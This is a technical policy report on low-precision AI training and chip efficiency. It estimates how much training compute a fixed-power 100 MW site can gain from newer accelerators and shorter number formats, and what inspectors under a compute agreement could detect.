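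4-bit training would still be worthwhile for a developer if it ran more than 1.5 times as fast, and the best number of bits depends on this tradeoff between speed and precision. Kumar and his coauthors estimate it at about 7 or 8. *QuEST*, which used a better rounding method, found that 4 bits beat every higher precision. According to Agrusa and colleagues, a 2025 paper called *Quartet* refined the laws further by treating rounding error in the forward multiplication as a reduction in the effective number of parameters, and bias in the other two multiplications as a reduction in the effective amount of data. None of these laws has much theory behind it. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), an early attempt to provide some, describes current understanding as mostly empirical.

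Developers can also close most of the gap with little loss of speed by switching to BF16 late in training. When NVIDIA switched its 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model to BF16 for the last 18 percent of training, the final loss matched the 8-bit model's. Switching only the forward multiplication put 6 percent of the computation in BF16 and cut the gap from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent. If 4-bit training is 1.5 times as fast as BF16, a run that uses BF16 for the last 18 percent is 1.38 times as fast as one entirely in BF16. The switch therefore reduces speed by 8 percent, which is much better than losing a third of the compute. The recovery in loss suggests that much of the gap is rounding noise in a model that has learned nearly as much as its 8-bit counterpart.

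### How a few slow layers limit the gain

Leaving 15 percent of the layers in BF16 costs more speed than it may seem. If a share f of the matrix work runs in a format that is s times as fast as BF16, it takes f ÷ s of the original time. Adding up the formats gives

**speedup = 1 ÷ (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)**

Rubin's peak speed in FP4 is 8.75 times its peak in BF16, and its peak in FP8 is 4.4 times. If 85 percent of the work runs in FP4 and 15 percent in BF16, it takes 0.85 ÷ 8.75 + 0.15 = 0.247 times as long as running everything in BF16, a speedup of 4.0. The BF16 layers take 61 percent of that time. Running everything in FP8 would be slightly faster, with a speedup of 4.4. If the 15 percent runs in FP8 instead of BF16 and the rest stays in FP4, the speedup rises to 7.6.

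| Chip | All FP8 | 85% FP4, 15% BF16 | 85% FP4, 15% FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| GB300 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Rubin | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

NVIDIA's published FP4 method keeps the sensitive layers in BF16. It is still clearly faster than FP8 training on the two Blackwell chips, but not on Rubin, where FP8 gained far more speed than BF16. Anyone training in FP4 on Rubin therefore has a strong reason to move those layers to FP8.

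Most of the layers that can't be trained in 4-bit numbers can probably use 8-bit numbers instead of BF16. NVIDIA's paper recommends BF16 or 8-bit numbers for the final layers, and Nemotron 3 Super uses 8 bits for one type of layer in which NVFP4 rounded too many values to zero. Some layers may still have to stay in BF16, as a few did in NVIDIA's 8-bit model. With 85 percent of the work in FP4, 10 percent in FP8 and 5 percent in BF16, Rubin would do the work 5.9 times as fast as it would entirely in BF16.

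These figures apply only to matrix multiplication in the linear layers. If that takes 70 percent of a BF16 training step and nothing else gets faster, making the multiplications 7.6 times as fast makes the whole step 2.6 times as fast, and making them 4.4 times as fast makes it 2.2 times as fast. If multiplication takes only half of the step, the whole step becomes 1.8 or 1.6 times as fast. In that case, moving from FP8 to FP4 nearly doubles the speed of arithmetic but adds less than 10 percent to the speed of training.

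### Measured speeds

Published measurements are closer to the low end of these estimates. Dory trained about 20 percent faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. It has 4 billion parameters, so its multiplications are relatively small, and the fixed overhead of rounding and rescaling takes up a larger share of its training time than it would for a large model.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measured several methods on GB200s with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens. The first two 4-bit methods in the table use NVIDIA's standard software. The other two use MXFP4 in every block and custom programs that avoid writing intermediate results to memory. The last column multiplies each method's speed by the share of compute it keeps, which is calculated from the formula above and the measured BF16 loss of 2.36.

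| Method | Speed relative to BF16 | Extra loss | Speed adjusted for loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.9% | 1.2 |
| NVFP4 in every block | 1.47 | 1.3% | 1.1 |
| MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 2.1% | 1.2 |
| MXFP4 without it | 2.01 | 6.5% | 0.5 |

The fastest method is the worst after adjusting for loss, since it would do about half as much useful training as BF16 in the same time. Adding the Hadamard transform reduces speed by less than 2 percent and removes two-thirds of the extra loss. The adjusted figures are rough because each method had only one run, the batch settings differed, and the MXFP4 model with the transform did slightly better than BF16 on a separate set of text. The GB200's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, but no method in the table did much more than double the training speed.

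MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by an industry consortium, accounts for differences in loss by timing how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed accuracy. If a method makes the model learn less from each token, training takes longer. But MLPerf runs last minutes, so they cannot reveal a failure that appears after 300 billion tokens.

NVIDIA entered the first 4-bit results in November 2025, using NVFP4 for most of each run and FP8 for the last few steps. On Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model, it reports 42 percent more performance per Blackwell GPU than in the previous round. Part of that gain came from better software. With about the same number of chips, Blackwell was three times as fast as Hopper, the H100's generation.

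Software can matter as much as the move to a shorter format. In the three months to June 2026, NVIDIA raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second, or from 26 to 33 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak. Part of the work was moving attention to 8 bits, and much of the rest was removing delays, such as those from accelerators waiting for instructions from the CPU.

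Rubin's first training results came out on November 16, 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports up to twice the performance of the GB300's generation, although Rubin's peak is 2.3 times as high in FP4 and 3.5 times as high in FP8. Rubin is rated for 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power, so its best result works out to 1.2 to 1.6 times as much training per joule of accelerator energy. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, expects further gains from software, which is plausible given how much the GB300 improved after its release.

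Some MLPerf comparisons make Rubin look much better than that. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026) reports that time for 1,024 Rubin chips. In June, 8,192 GB300s had taken 2.02 minutes. When chips are multiplied by minutes, Rubin looks 3.9 times as fast per chip, mostly because its cluster was smaller. Spreading a two-minute job over eight times as many chips wastes a lot of their time, and a run that lasts for months would divide the work differently.

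## How much compute an unchanged 100-megawatt site can gain

Suppose a data center draws a constant 100 MW and trains models in BF16 on H100s. If its owner replaces the chips, moves to shorter number formats and improves the cooling without drawing more power, the site's theoretical peak compute could grow by a factor of 11 to 24. At the speeds measured so far, the training it completes would grow by a factor of only about 2.5 to 6.

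### One overhead for every chip

The simplest estimate applies Epoch AI's facility overhead of 2.44 to every chip, so 41 of the 100 MW reach the accelerators. That is enough for 58,500 H100s at 700 watts each, with a combined BF16 peak of 58 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second). At 40 percent utilization, the site would do 2.0×10^26 operations in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), about twice the figure Ostrovsky gives for recent frontier training.

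Forty percent utilization is a reasonable figure for a large BF16 run. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's benchmark cluster reached about 54 percent training Llama 3 405B on up to 2,304 H100s, whereas Meta reached 41 percent training the actual model on 16,000.

The table repeats the calculation for other chips and formats. The ranges for Rubin cover its 2,300-watt and 1,800-watt settings, on the optimistic assumption that the chip loses no speed at 1,800 watts.

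| Chip and format | Chips housed | Peak (exaFLOP/s) | Training compute in 100 days at 40% utilization (10^26 FLOP) | Peak relative to H100 in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 102,500 | 32 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| H100, BF16 | 58,500 | 58 | 2.0 | 1 |
| H100, FP8 | 58,500 | 116 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| GB200, FP8 | 34,200 | 171 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| GB200, FP4 | 34,200 | 342 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 17,800–22,800 | 71–91 | 2.5–3.1 | 1.2–1.6 |
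| Rubin, FP8 | 17,800–22,800 | 312–398 | 10.8–13.8 | 5.4–6.9 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 17,800–22,800 | 624–797 | 21.6–27.5 | 10.8–13.8 |

Chips draw more power with each generation, so the site can run fewer of them. It ends up with less than half as many chips as it started with, but its peak compute is 11 to 14 times as high.

Epoch AI derived its overhead multiplier of 2.44 from GB200 systems, so it might not suit an H100 site. Patel and Nishball's energy figures provide a way to check it. They estimate that training GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, takes 3.63 joules per token in BF16, including cooling and all other equipment. An H100 running at 54 percent of its peak processes about 509 tokens of GPT-3 a second, so the site must supply about 1,850 watts per chip. Multiplying the H100's 700 watts by 2.44 gives 1,710 watts. The two results agree within 8 percent, so the H100 baseline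 is probably about right.

### NVIDIA's specification for 100 megawatts

NVIDIA has published a specification for a 100 MW Rubin site with 40,000 accelerators, about twice as many as the fixed overhead allows. The site's dense peaks are 160 exaFLOP/s in BF16, 700 in FP8 and 1,400 in FP4, which are 2.8, 12 and 24 times the H100 site's BF16 peak. A site that started with A100s would gain a factor of 44 by moving to Rubin in FP4. At 40 percent utilization, 100 days of FP4 training would total 4.8×10^27 operations.

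The specification allows 2,500 watts of site power per accelerator, while the fixed overhead allows 5,600 watts at Rubin's faster setting. The table divides the difference into four parts, on the assumption that NVIDIA's 2,500-watt figure excludes the network between racks. If the figure includes that network, the racks have even less power than the last row implies.

| Assumption | Fixed overhead | NVIDIA's 100 MW site | Chips multiplied by |
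|---|---|---|---|
| Rack power ÷ accelerator power | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.12 |
| Network between racks | 1.14 | left out | 1.14 |
| Cooling and power losses | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.27 |
| Power available to each rack | full rating (227 kW) | 164 kW | 1.39 |

In the first and third rows, lower overhead lets the site supply more chips at full power. In the last row, the site adds chips without adding the power to run them all at full speed.

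### Why 40,000 accelerators could not all train at peak speed

If cooling and power losses add 10 percent to the computing equipment's draw, 91 megawatts reaches that equipment, or 164 kilowatts per rack. That is less than a full rack's rating of about 190 kilowatts at the slower setting.

The chips would therefore have to slow down. If the whole 63-kilowatt cut, from 227 to 164 kilowatts per rack, comes from the accelerators, each one has to drop from 2,300 watts to about 1,420. In the tests by Colangelo and colleagues, H200s lost 1 percent of their speed for every 1.27 to 1.43 percent of power saved. If Rubin behaves similarly, its accelerators would run 27 to 30 percent slower, and the site's FP4 peak would drop from 1,400 exaFLOP/s to about 1,000, or from 24 to 17 times the H100 site's BF16 peak.

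The same power could instead run 28,800 Rubin accelerators at their full rating, with a combined peak also of about 1,000 exaFLOP/s. The other 11,200 chips would add almost nothing to a steady training job.

They are more useful for serving models. In a test of Rubin racks running DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA cut the power reserved for each rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without losing throughput. Both figures are well below 164 kilowatts, so 100 MW could plausibly support 40,000 accelerators for inference. NVIDIA expects a site that starts out mostly training models to install fewer racks, because each will draw more power, and to add the rest as its work shifts toward inference.

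Another of NVIDIA's power budgets leaves less for AI work. Of 100 MW from the grid, it assigns 20 MW to facility overhead and 10 MW to losses in the racks, and deducts another 10 MW for failures, restarts and time spent saving copies of the model. The remaining 60 MW provides 1,500 watts for each of 40,000 accelerators. The budget describes a representative site rather than the Rubin design in particular, but it is another reason to treat 1,400 exaFLOP/s as the sum of the chips' ratings, not a speed the site could sustain.

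### How much of the gain measured training keeps

Even with enough power, a site would gain less than a factor of 11 in training because of mixed formats, work other than matrix multiplication, and rounding. Measured speeds include most of these losses, so they give a better estimate than estimating each loss separately.

No one has published a direct comparison between H100s training in BF16 and Rubins training in FP4, but several published results can be combined to estimate the gain. Patel and Nishball estimate that an H100 site uses 2.46 joules per token to train GPT-3 in FP8, compared with 3.63 in BF16. Moving to FP8 therefore gives about 1.5 times as much training per joule, although it doubles the chip's peak throughput.

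The next step is to replace chips of the H100's generation with Blackwell chips and train mostly in NVFP4. NVIDIA measured a threefold speedup on the dense Llama 3.1 405B, which works out to about 1.75 times as much training per joule. On DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the best GB300 speed NVIDIA has reported is 4.5 times its earlier H100 speed, at twice the power.

Rubin's gain over the GB300 depends heavily on the model being trained. The twofold speedup in the MLPerf results of November 2026 was for DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA reports that on the other six tests, each Rubin accelerator was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a GB300 accelerator. Rubin's rated power is higher by a similar factor, so training per joule may hardly have improved on those six tests. One of the two lowest results came from a test of reinforcement learning, in which a 397-billion-parameter model practices on tasks.

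The table multiplies these steps. The figures are for training per joule of accelerator energy.

| Step | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 to FP8 on the H100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| H100 to Blackwell | 1.75 | 2.2 |
| Blackwell to Rubin | 0.9–1.2 | 1.2–1.6 |
| All steps | 2.4–3.2 | 4.0–5.2 |

The figures in this chain are not fully comparable. The first mixture-of-experts figure comes from a dense model. The dense column also assumes that the H100-generation run used FP8 and that the GB300 trains no better per joule than the GB200. An error in either assumption could shift the total by tens of percent, but could not bring it close to 11.

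MLPerf results already include the harm from rounding in a short run, but a long run might lose more. Switching to BF16 late in the run would recover most of that loss but slow the run by about 8 percent. Without the switch, the loss could be as much as a third.

Facility design restores some of the gain. Rubin's racks spend a smaller share of their power on equipment other than accelerators, which adds 5 to 12 percent even if the owner keeps the old cooling plant. New cooling can add up to 27 percent. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell systems, which still use air for a fifth of their cooling, and 1.1 for Rubin, which is entirely liquid-cooled. An older building may not reach 1.1. Ibarra and colleagues compare Rubin with Blackwell at the same PUE because most data centers have to accommodate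 a variety of systems.

With these adjustments, the site can do about 2.5 to 6 times as much training as it did with H100s in BF16. The H100s did 2.0×10^26 operations in 100 days. In the same time, the refitted site would do as much training as H100s could do with 5×10^26 to 1.2×10^27 operations.

The range should rise as programmers learn to use Rubin. Patel and Nishball found that software improvements alone made H100s 57 percent faster at training GPT-3 in BF16 and 34 percent faster in FP8 during 2024, the second year after the chip entered mass production. If Rubin gains a third over the speeds in its first benchmarks, the upper end of the range rises to about 8. But Rubin can run programs written for Blackwell, so its first results may already include some of the easy improvements.

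### How much comes from the chip, the format and the building

| Source of the gain | Peak, with NVIDIA's 40,000 chips | Measured training |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 instead of BF16 on the H100 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Rubin in FP4 instead of the H100 in FP8 | 5.4–6.9 | 1.6–3.5 |
| Facility design and power sharing | 1.8–2.2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Late switch to BF16 | – | 0.9 |
| Total | 24 | about 2.5–6 |

The second row combines a new chip with a new format because the H100 has no fast 4-bit circuits. At peak, switching from the H100 to Rubin in FP8 multiplies compute by 2.7 to 3.4, and switching from FP8 to FP4 on Rubin then doubles it. In total, shorter formats account for a factor of 4 and the new chip for a factor of about 3.

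The split changes if the owner replaces the chips first and keeps training in BF16. The new chips then contribute a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6, and the later move to FP4 contributes 8.75. The order matters because NVIDIA devoted most of Rubin's extra circuitry to short formats. Keeping the H100s and moving to FP8 doubles the peak, which is a larger gain than buying Rubins and staying in BF16. Moving to Rubins and FP4 gives a factor of 11 to 14 before any change to the building.

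The building affects specified performance more than measured training performance, mostly because the specification includes chips that share power. A site that serves models for part of the day may still benefit from those chips.

### What the meter would show

A meter at the site's grid connection would read 100 MW both before and after the refit. Power would dip while the old racks were off and the new ones were not yet running, and the depth of the dip would depend on how much of the site was offline at once. A full shutdown of 30 days would cut the year's energy use by 8 percent and be easy to see in monthly bills. But power also drops during maintenance, between training runs and after failures. Reflection's training run stopped and restarted 103 times in three weeks. A long dip would give an inspector a reason to ask what happened, but it would not establish that anyone had replaced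 the chips.

A more detailed power recording might reveal somewhat more, because power rises and falls with each training step and a faster chip may finish a step sooner. But the length of a step also depends on the model, the batch of text and the number of chips working together, so a change in timing could just mean that the developer had started a different run.

Counting cooling equipment in satellite images would not show whether the site's compute had increased either, because a site that still draws 100 MW has about as much heat to remove as before. An analyst who did not know about the new chips would keep using the old compute figure.

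### Other signs of new hardware

Under the fixed overhead, replacing every H100 with Rubins would mean removing about 7,300 eight-chip servers and bringing in 250 to 320 racks of 72 chips each. Under NVIDIA's specification, it would take 556 racks. For comparison, NVIDIA has announced a project in Japan, which it calls the world's first national AI infrastructure, with 27,500 Rubin accelerators. Chip makers, server assemblers, shippers and customs offices would all have records of an order this size.

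Accountants would also notice a refit. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 rack costs a very large buyer about $3.9 million, including networking and storage. Refitting the site would take about 470 of these racks and cost roughly $1.9 billion. Rubin racks cost more, but the site would need fewer of them. A public company would struggle to leave that much spending out of its accounts, but a state project might not publish any.

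Building work would provide further evidence, especially at an older site. Most H100 servers use air cooling, while Rubin racks need liquid cooling throughout, so the owner would have to install pipes, pumps and units that transfer heat from the racks' coolant to the building's water. The owner might also replace some outdoor chillers with dry coolers, which use fans and outside air to cool water. Satellite images could show that change even though the total heat stays the same. Inside, an inspector would see fewer racks, each with much heavier electrical and coolant connections.

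Moving from Blackwell to Rubin would leave fewer signs, because both use liquid-cooled racks of 72 accelerators. NVIDIA advertises a "seamless transition from prior generations", but the building may still need work because a Rubin rack at its highest setting is rated for about 1.8 times the power of a GB200 rack. NVIDIA recommends sizing the electrical supply and cooling at each rack for that setting, and says that an existing site must check its cooling, network and floor space before using spare power for more racks. An owner could avoid some of the work by installing fewer racks or running them at lower power, but would gain less compute. This refit would roughly double the site's FP4 peak, so it is the hardware change that a verifier would most need delivery records or an inspection to detect.

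A site can raise its peak throughput without new hardware by changing the number format. Moving from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak of an H100 site. Moving from BF16 to FP4 quadruples the peak of a GB200 site and multiplies that of a Rubin site by 8.75. To estimate a Rubin site's training compute, an inspector who had counted every accelerator would still need to know which formats the training software used.

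## How long the gains can continue

A site with a fixed power supply that already trains in FP8 on Rubin accelerators could still increase its peak compute about 20-fold over a ten-year agreement and about 75-fold over twenty years. These are central estimates, and other defensible assumptions put the ten-year growth anywhere from 5-fold to more than 100-fold. Most of the growth would come from better chips, because developers can shorten their number formats only a few more times.

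Chips whose efficiency improves by 34 percent a year, the long-run 16-bit trend, become 19 times as efficient in ten years and about 350 times as efficient in twenty. At 40 percent a year, the multiples are 29 and 840. Smaller number formats offer a more limited gain, because a developer who trains in FP8 can halve the number of bits only three times, to four, two and then one. If each halving doubled the speed of training, the three together would make it eight times as fast, about the same gain as seven years of chip improvement at 34 percent.

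### The energy floor in ordinary silicon

Nearly all chips, including AI accelerators, use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could ever become. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

**energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per meter × wire length × wires × voltage²**

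| Quantity | Range at the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | A bit needs well over 4×10^-21 joules to survive random thermal motion |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and about a tenth switch at a time |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one per switch |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | About 240 today |
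| Capacitance per meter | 20 to 200 picofarads | About 200 today, almost unchanged since 2007 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

With every quantity at the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale), switching and wiring each take about 5×10^-17 joules per operation, which allows 9×10^15 operations per joule. Ho and his coauthors drew thousands of random combinations of values and got a central estimate of 4.7×10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. This estimate is lower than the first because a high value for either switching or wiring is enough to raise the total energy. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so roughly two-thirds of the combinations should fall between 10^15 and 2.4×10^16.

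The limit depends heavily on voltage. Some of the research that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. Using that value and leaving the other inputs at their midpoints cuts the limit from 9×10^15 to 3.5×10^15.

### How close current chips are

The limit is for 4-bit numbers, so it must be converted before it can be compared with other formats. Ho and his coauthors assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which makes the 16-bit limit a sixteenth of the 4-bit one. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses the same rule and rounds the result to 3×10^14.

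| Format | Central limit (operations per joule) | Rubin's peak | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 4.7×10^15 | 1.5–1.9×10^13 | 240–310 times |
| FP8 | 1.2×10^15 | 7.6–9.7×10^12 | 120–155 times |
| BF16 | 2.9×10^14 | 1.7–2.2×10^12 | 130–170 times |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 had room for a 207-fold improvement. Comparing its 16-bit speed with the 4-bit limit would give more than 3,000-fold. *GATE* makes a similar comparison. It calculates its limit on computation per dollar from the 4-bit figure but starts from the H100's 16-bit speed, so some of the hardware progress left in the model is a change of format.

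The square rule, under which halving the bits quarters the energy, is doubtful. In the circuits simulated by Wang and colleagues, halving the bits only halved the energy. If that also held at the limit, the H100's room for improvement would be about 840-fold. The estimate also depends on the type of multiplier. The model starts from a 4-bit integer multiplier, which forms 16 one-bit products, as many as an E4M3 multiplier and four times as many as an FP4 one. The choice of scaling rule and the choice of multiplier each change the estimate by a factor of four, slightly less than its standard deviation.

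If efficiency kept growing by 34 percent a year from that of Rubin at FP4, chips would reach the central estimate of the physical limit in about 19 years. They would reach a limit one standard deviation lower in about 14 years, and one standard deviation higher in about 25. A ten-year agreement would probably end before chips reached the limit, but a twenty-year one might not.

### Higher and lower limits

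*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) gives a much lower limit than Ho et al. On the industry's roadmap, the energy of a logic signal falls by only another factor of two, and thermal noise becomes a problem after a further factor of about four. Ho et al.'s limit is higher partly because they allow voltages and wire lengths well below those on the roadmap.

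Efficiency per operation can improve by more than the eightfold limit per signal, because designers can also reduce the number of signals an operation needs. Frank and Edwards compare the leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022 and find that efficiency rose about 40,000-fold, with devices and architecture each contributing a factor of about 200. AI accelerators have already made some of the architectural savings, such as spreading the energy of an instruction over thousands of multiplications, so they probably have less left to gain this way.

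In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues calculate that a state-of-the-art transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules) to switch, about a hundred times the 0.4 attojoules that reliable digital logic needs. They doubt that better digital switches alone can deliver very large savings, because one multiplication and addition takes thousands of switching events. They propose analog hardware, which would replace those events with a few transfers of charge and use 1 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) per operation.

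Mamaluy and colleagues describe that range as 100 to 10,000 times better than today's systems, which seems too high for low-precision training. Liu and colleagues measured 370 femtojoules per FP8 operation on a B200, and Rubin's FP4 peak implies 51 to 66 femtojoules, so on paper a digital chip is already inside the range.

The CMOS limit applies only to circuits that turn the energy of each signal into heat. Adiabatic circuits charge and discharge their wires gradually and recover most of the energy. Preliminary calculations by Frank and Edwards put the efficiency gain at up to nearly 400 times. But each gate works slowly, so a developer would need far more gates to reach the same speed. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that circuits at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, could perform about 3×10^19 8-bit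 operations per joule, more than a million times today's efficiency. Neither figure is a reasonable basis for planning an agreement, but one meant to last a very long time would need a way to respond if such hardware appeared.

### Training below four bits

Some models already use ternary weights, which are restricted to −1, 0 or 1 and take about 1.58 bits each. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists examples with up to 27 billion parameters. These models need few resources to store and serve, but training them saves little or no energy. The usual method keeps a higher-precision copy of every weight and rounds it for the forward multiplication. *pQuant* (2026) reports that training uses more memory than ordinary training because it keeps both a 16-bit and a 1-bit copy, and that the extra rounding steps run in high precision.

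*QuEST* trained models stably with 1-bit weights and 1-bit inputs to each layer, but kept two of the three matrix multiplications, those in the backward pass, in 16 bits. Even if the forward multiplication took no time, training would be only 1.5 times as fast as in BF16. By comparison, Rubin's peak throughput is 4.4 times as high in FP8 as in BF16.

Low-bit training also gives worse models. *Continual Quantization-Aware Pre-Training* (2025) reports a test in which 10,000 steps of 16-bit training reached a loss of 2.95, while the same number of ternary steps reached about 3.15. Switching from 16-bit to ternary training after 2,000 steps gave about 3.09. The best time to switch is unsettled. According to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), the earlier ParetoQ study got its best results by spending about 90 percent of the training budget in full precision. A developer who did the same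 could speed up only the last tenth of the run, for a total gain of at most 11 percent.

Faster training would require short formats in all three multiplications. *1-Bit FQT* (Gao and Chen, 2024) tried this with 1-bit weights, inputs and gradients, and training ran up to 5.1 times as fast as at full precision. However, the experiments fine-tuned small image-recognition networks that had already learned most of what they needed. Nobody has shown that a large language model can be trained from scratch this way.

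Gradients are the main obstacle, and they cause trouble even at four bits. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) moved the three multiplications to MXFP4 one at a time while training an 8-billion-parameter model. The forward and input-gradient multiplications did little harm, but the weight-gradient multiplication destabilized training. Stochastic rounding and randomized Hadamard transforms, both part of NVIDIA's recipe for NVFP4, did not help, but a Hadamard transform without the random sign flips did. Researchers still disagree about how to make 4-bit gradients work, so 2-bit gradients are unlikely to be ready soon.

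### Rubin's 3-bit weights

Rubin's 3-bit mode stores weights in fewer bits than FP4 but multiplies them in FP8, at half the peak speed of FP4, so it is not the next step after FP4. Each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight E4M3 values, and the chip looks up the full 8-bit value before multiplying. A block of 512 weights shares one table. As Ibarra and colleagues explain, the table adds 64 bits per block, so each weight takes 3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits.

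The mode saves memory and bandwidth, which mainly helps with serving models. The weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1,094 gigabytes instead of 1,488 in MXFP4, so they would fit on four Rubin accelerators instead of six.

Training would gain little because it reuses each weight so many times. The input-gradient multiplication also requires swapping the rows and columns of the weight matrix, which the mode can't do, so software would have to prepare a second compressed copy. Software would also have to keep rebuilding the tables because the weights change at every step.

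### How much growth still needs new power

Chip efficiency improves much more slowly than frontier training compute has grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts that growth at fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Efficiency gains of 40 percent a year and a yearly doubling of power together account for a factor of 2.8 a year. The remaining factor of 1.8 a year has to come from sources such as longer runs, shorter number formats and better utilization.

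If power had stayed constant, compute would have grown by a factor of at most 2.5 a year. Even that rate could not last, because training runs can't keep getting longer and number formats can't keep getting shorter. Growth would eventually slow to the pace of chip improvement.

Much of the growth in compute at the largest sites also comes from added power. In November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity, equal to 1.5 million H100s, and could supply about 946 MW to its computing equipment. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives Hyperion a planned 1,632 MW. Hyperion would have 2.5 times the compute of Colossus 2 and 1.7 times the power capacity, so more of the increase would come from power than from better chips.

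Growth in site power may soon slow. The largest site of November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has about 1,037 MW. If the largest site's power kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 3,500 MW by mid-2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so any site larger than Microsoft's by then would probably have to be under construction already.

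Further growth would be very hard to hide. Ostrovsky writes that if trends continue, training a frontier model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts.

### Projections for ten and twenty years

The projections start from Rubin accelerators training in FP8 and keep site power, facility overhead and utilization constant. In the low and central cases, chip improvement slows near the limit according to a rule from *GATE*: when chips have made half of the doublings available to them, yearly growth is half its original rate. If M is the total improvement available and g is the natural logarithm of the first year's multiple, then

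**improvement after t years = M^(1 − e^(−g × t ÷ ln M))**

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip improvement in the first year | 28% | 34% | 40%, never slowing |
| Total chip improvement available | 10 times | 280 times | Not reached within 20 years |
| Shortest usable training format | FP8 | FP4 | 2 bits |
| Gain from shorter formats | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Compute multiple after 10 years | 4.5 | 20 | 115 |
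| Compute multiple after 20 years | 7.6 | 75 | 3,300 |

The low case uses Frank and Edwards' limit, rounded up, and assumes no further savings from architecture. The central case uses the limit from Ho and colleagues, and its yearly chip improvement falls to 19 percent after ten years and 11 percent after twenty. The high case needs a limit well above Ho and colleagues' central estimate and a breakthrough in 2-bit training. In that case, chip improvement alone reaches 840-fold in twenty years, a little below the US Department of Energy's twenty-year target of a 1,000-fold gain in microelectronics efficiency.

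A site that still trains in BF16 on H100s would gain a further factor of 5.4 to 6.9 in peak compute by catching up with the starting point. The amount of training completed would probably grow less than these peak figures, as it did in the move from the H100 to Rubin.

At the recent pace, frontier training compute grows 20-fold in less than two years and 75-fold in less than three. In the central case, a site with constant power would therefore take ten years to achieve two years of growth at that pace. Even in the high case, twenty years at constant power would bring only about as much growth as five years at the recent pace.

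An agreement could change the rate of improvement. Electricity has been a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. If a limit made megawatts scarce, buyers would pay more for efficient chips and designers would try harder to provide them.

On the other hand, a pause might shrink the market that pays for chip research. In *GATE*, which measures hardware efficiency per dollar rather than per joule, cutting research spending by 90 percent reduces the yearly growth rate of efficiency by 28 percent under the default settings. The same reduction in growth rate would lower the central case's ten-year multiple from 20 to about 12. The effect of spending is very uncertain, though, and at the top of *GATE*'s range the same spending cut would reduce the growth rate by 90 percent.

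## Megawatts, chips or operations: what each kind of limit counts

In the central projection, the peak compute of a site with a fixed power supply grows 20-fold in ten years. Limiting the site's operations per second instead would prevent this growth, but inspectors would have to find out which chips the site had and decide which number format to rate them in, neither of which is necessary for measuring its power use.

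| Unit | What it limits | What an inspector needs to know | Effect of moving a Rubin from BF16 to FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Operations in one training run | Model size and amount of data, or chip records | Same total, reached up to 8.75 times as fast |
| FLOP/s | Peak speed of a cluster | Number and type of chips, and the format | Rises 8.75-fold |
| Chip count | Number of accelerators | Number of chips | None |
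| H100-equivalents | Peak speed relative to an H100 | Number and type of chips, and the basis of comparison | Depends on the comparison |
| TPP | Peak speed times bit length | Number and type of chips, and the format | Rises 2.2-fold |
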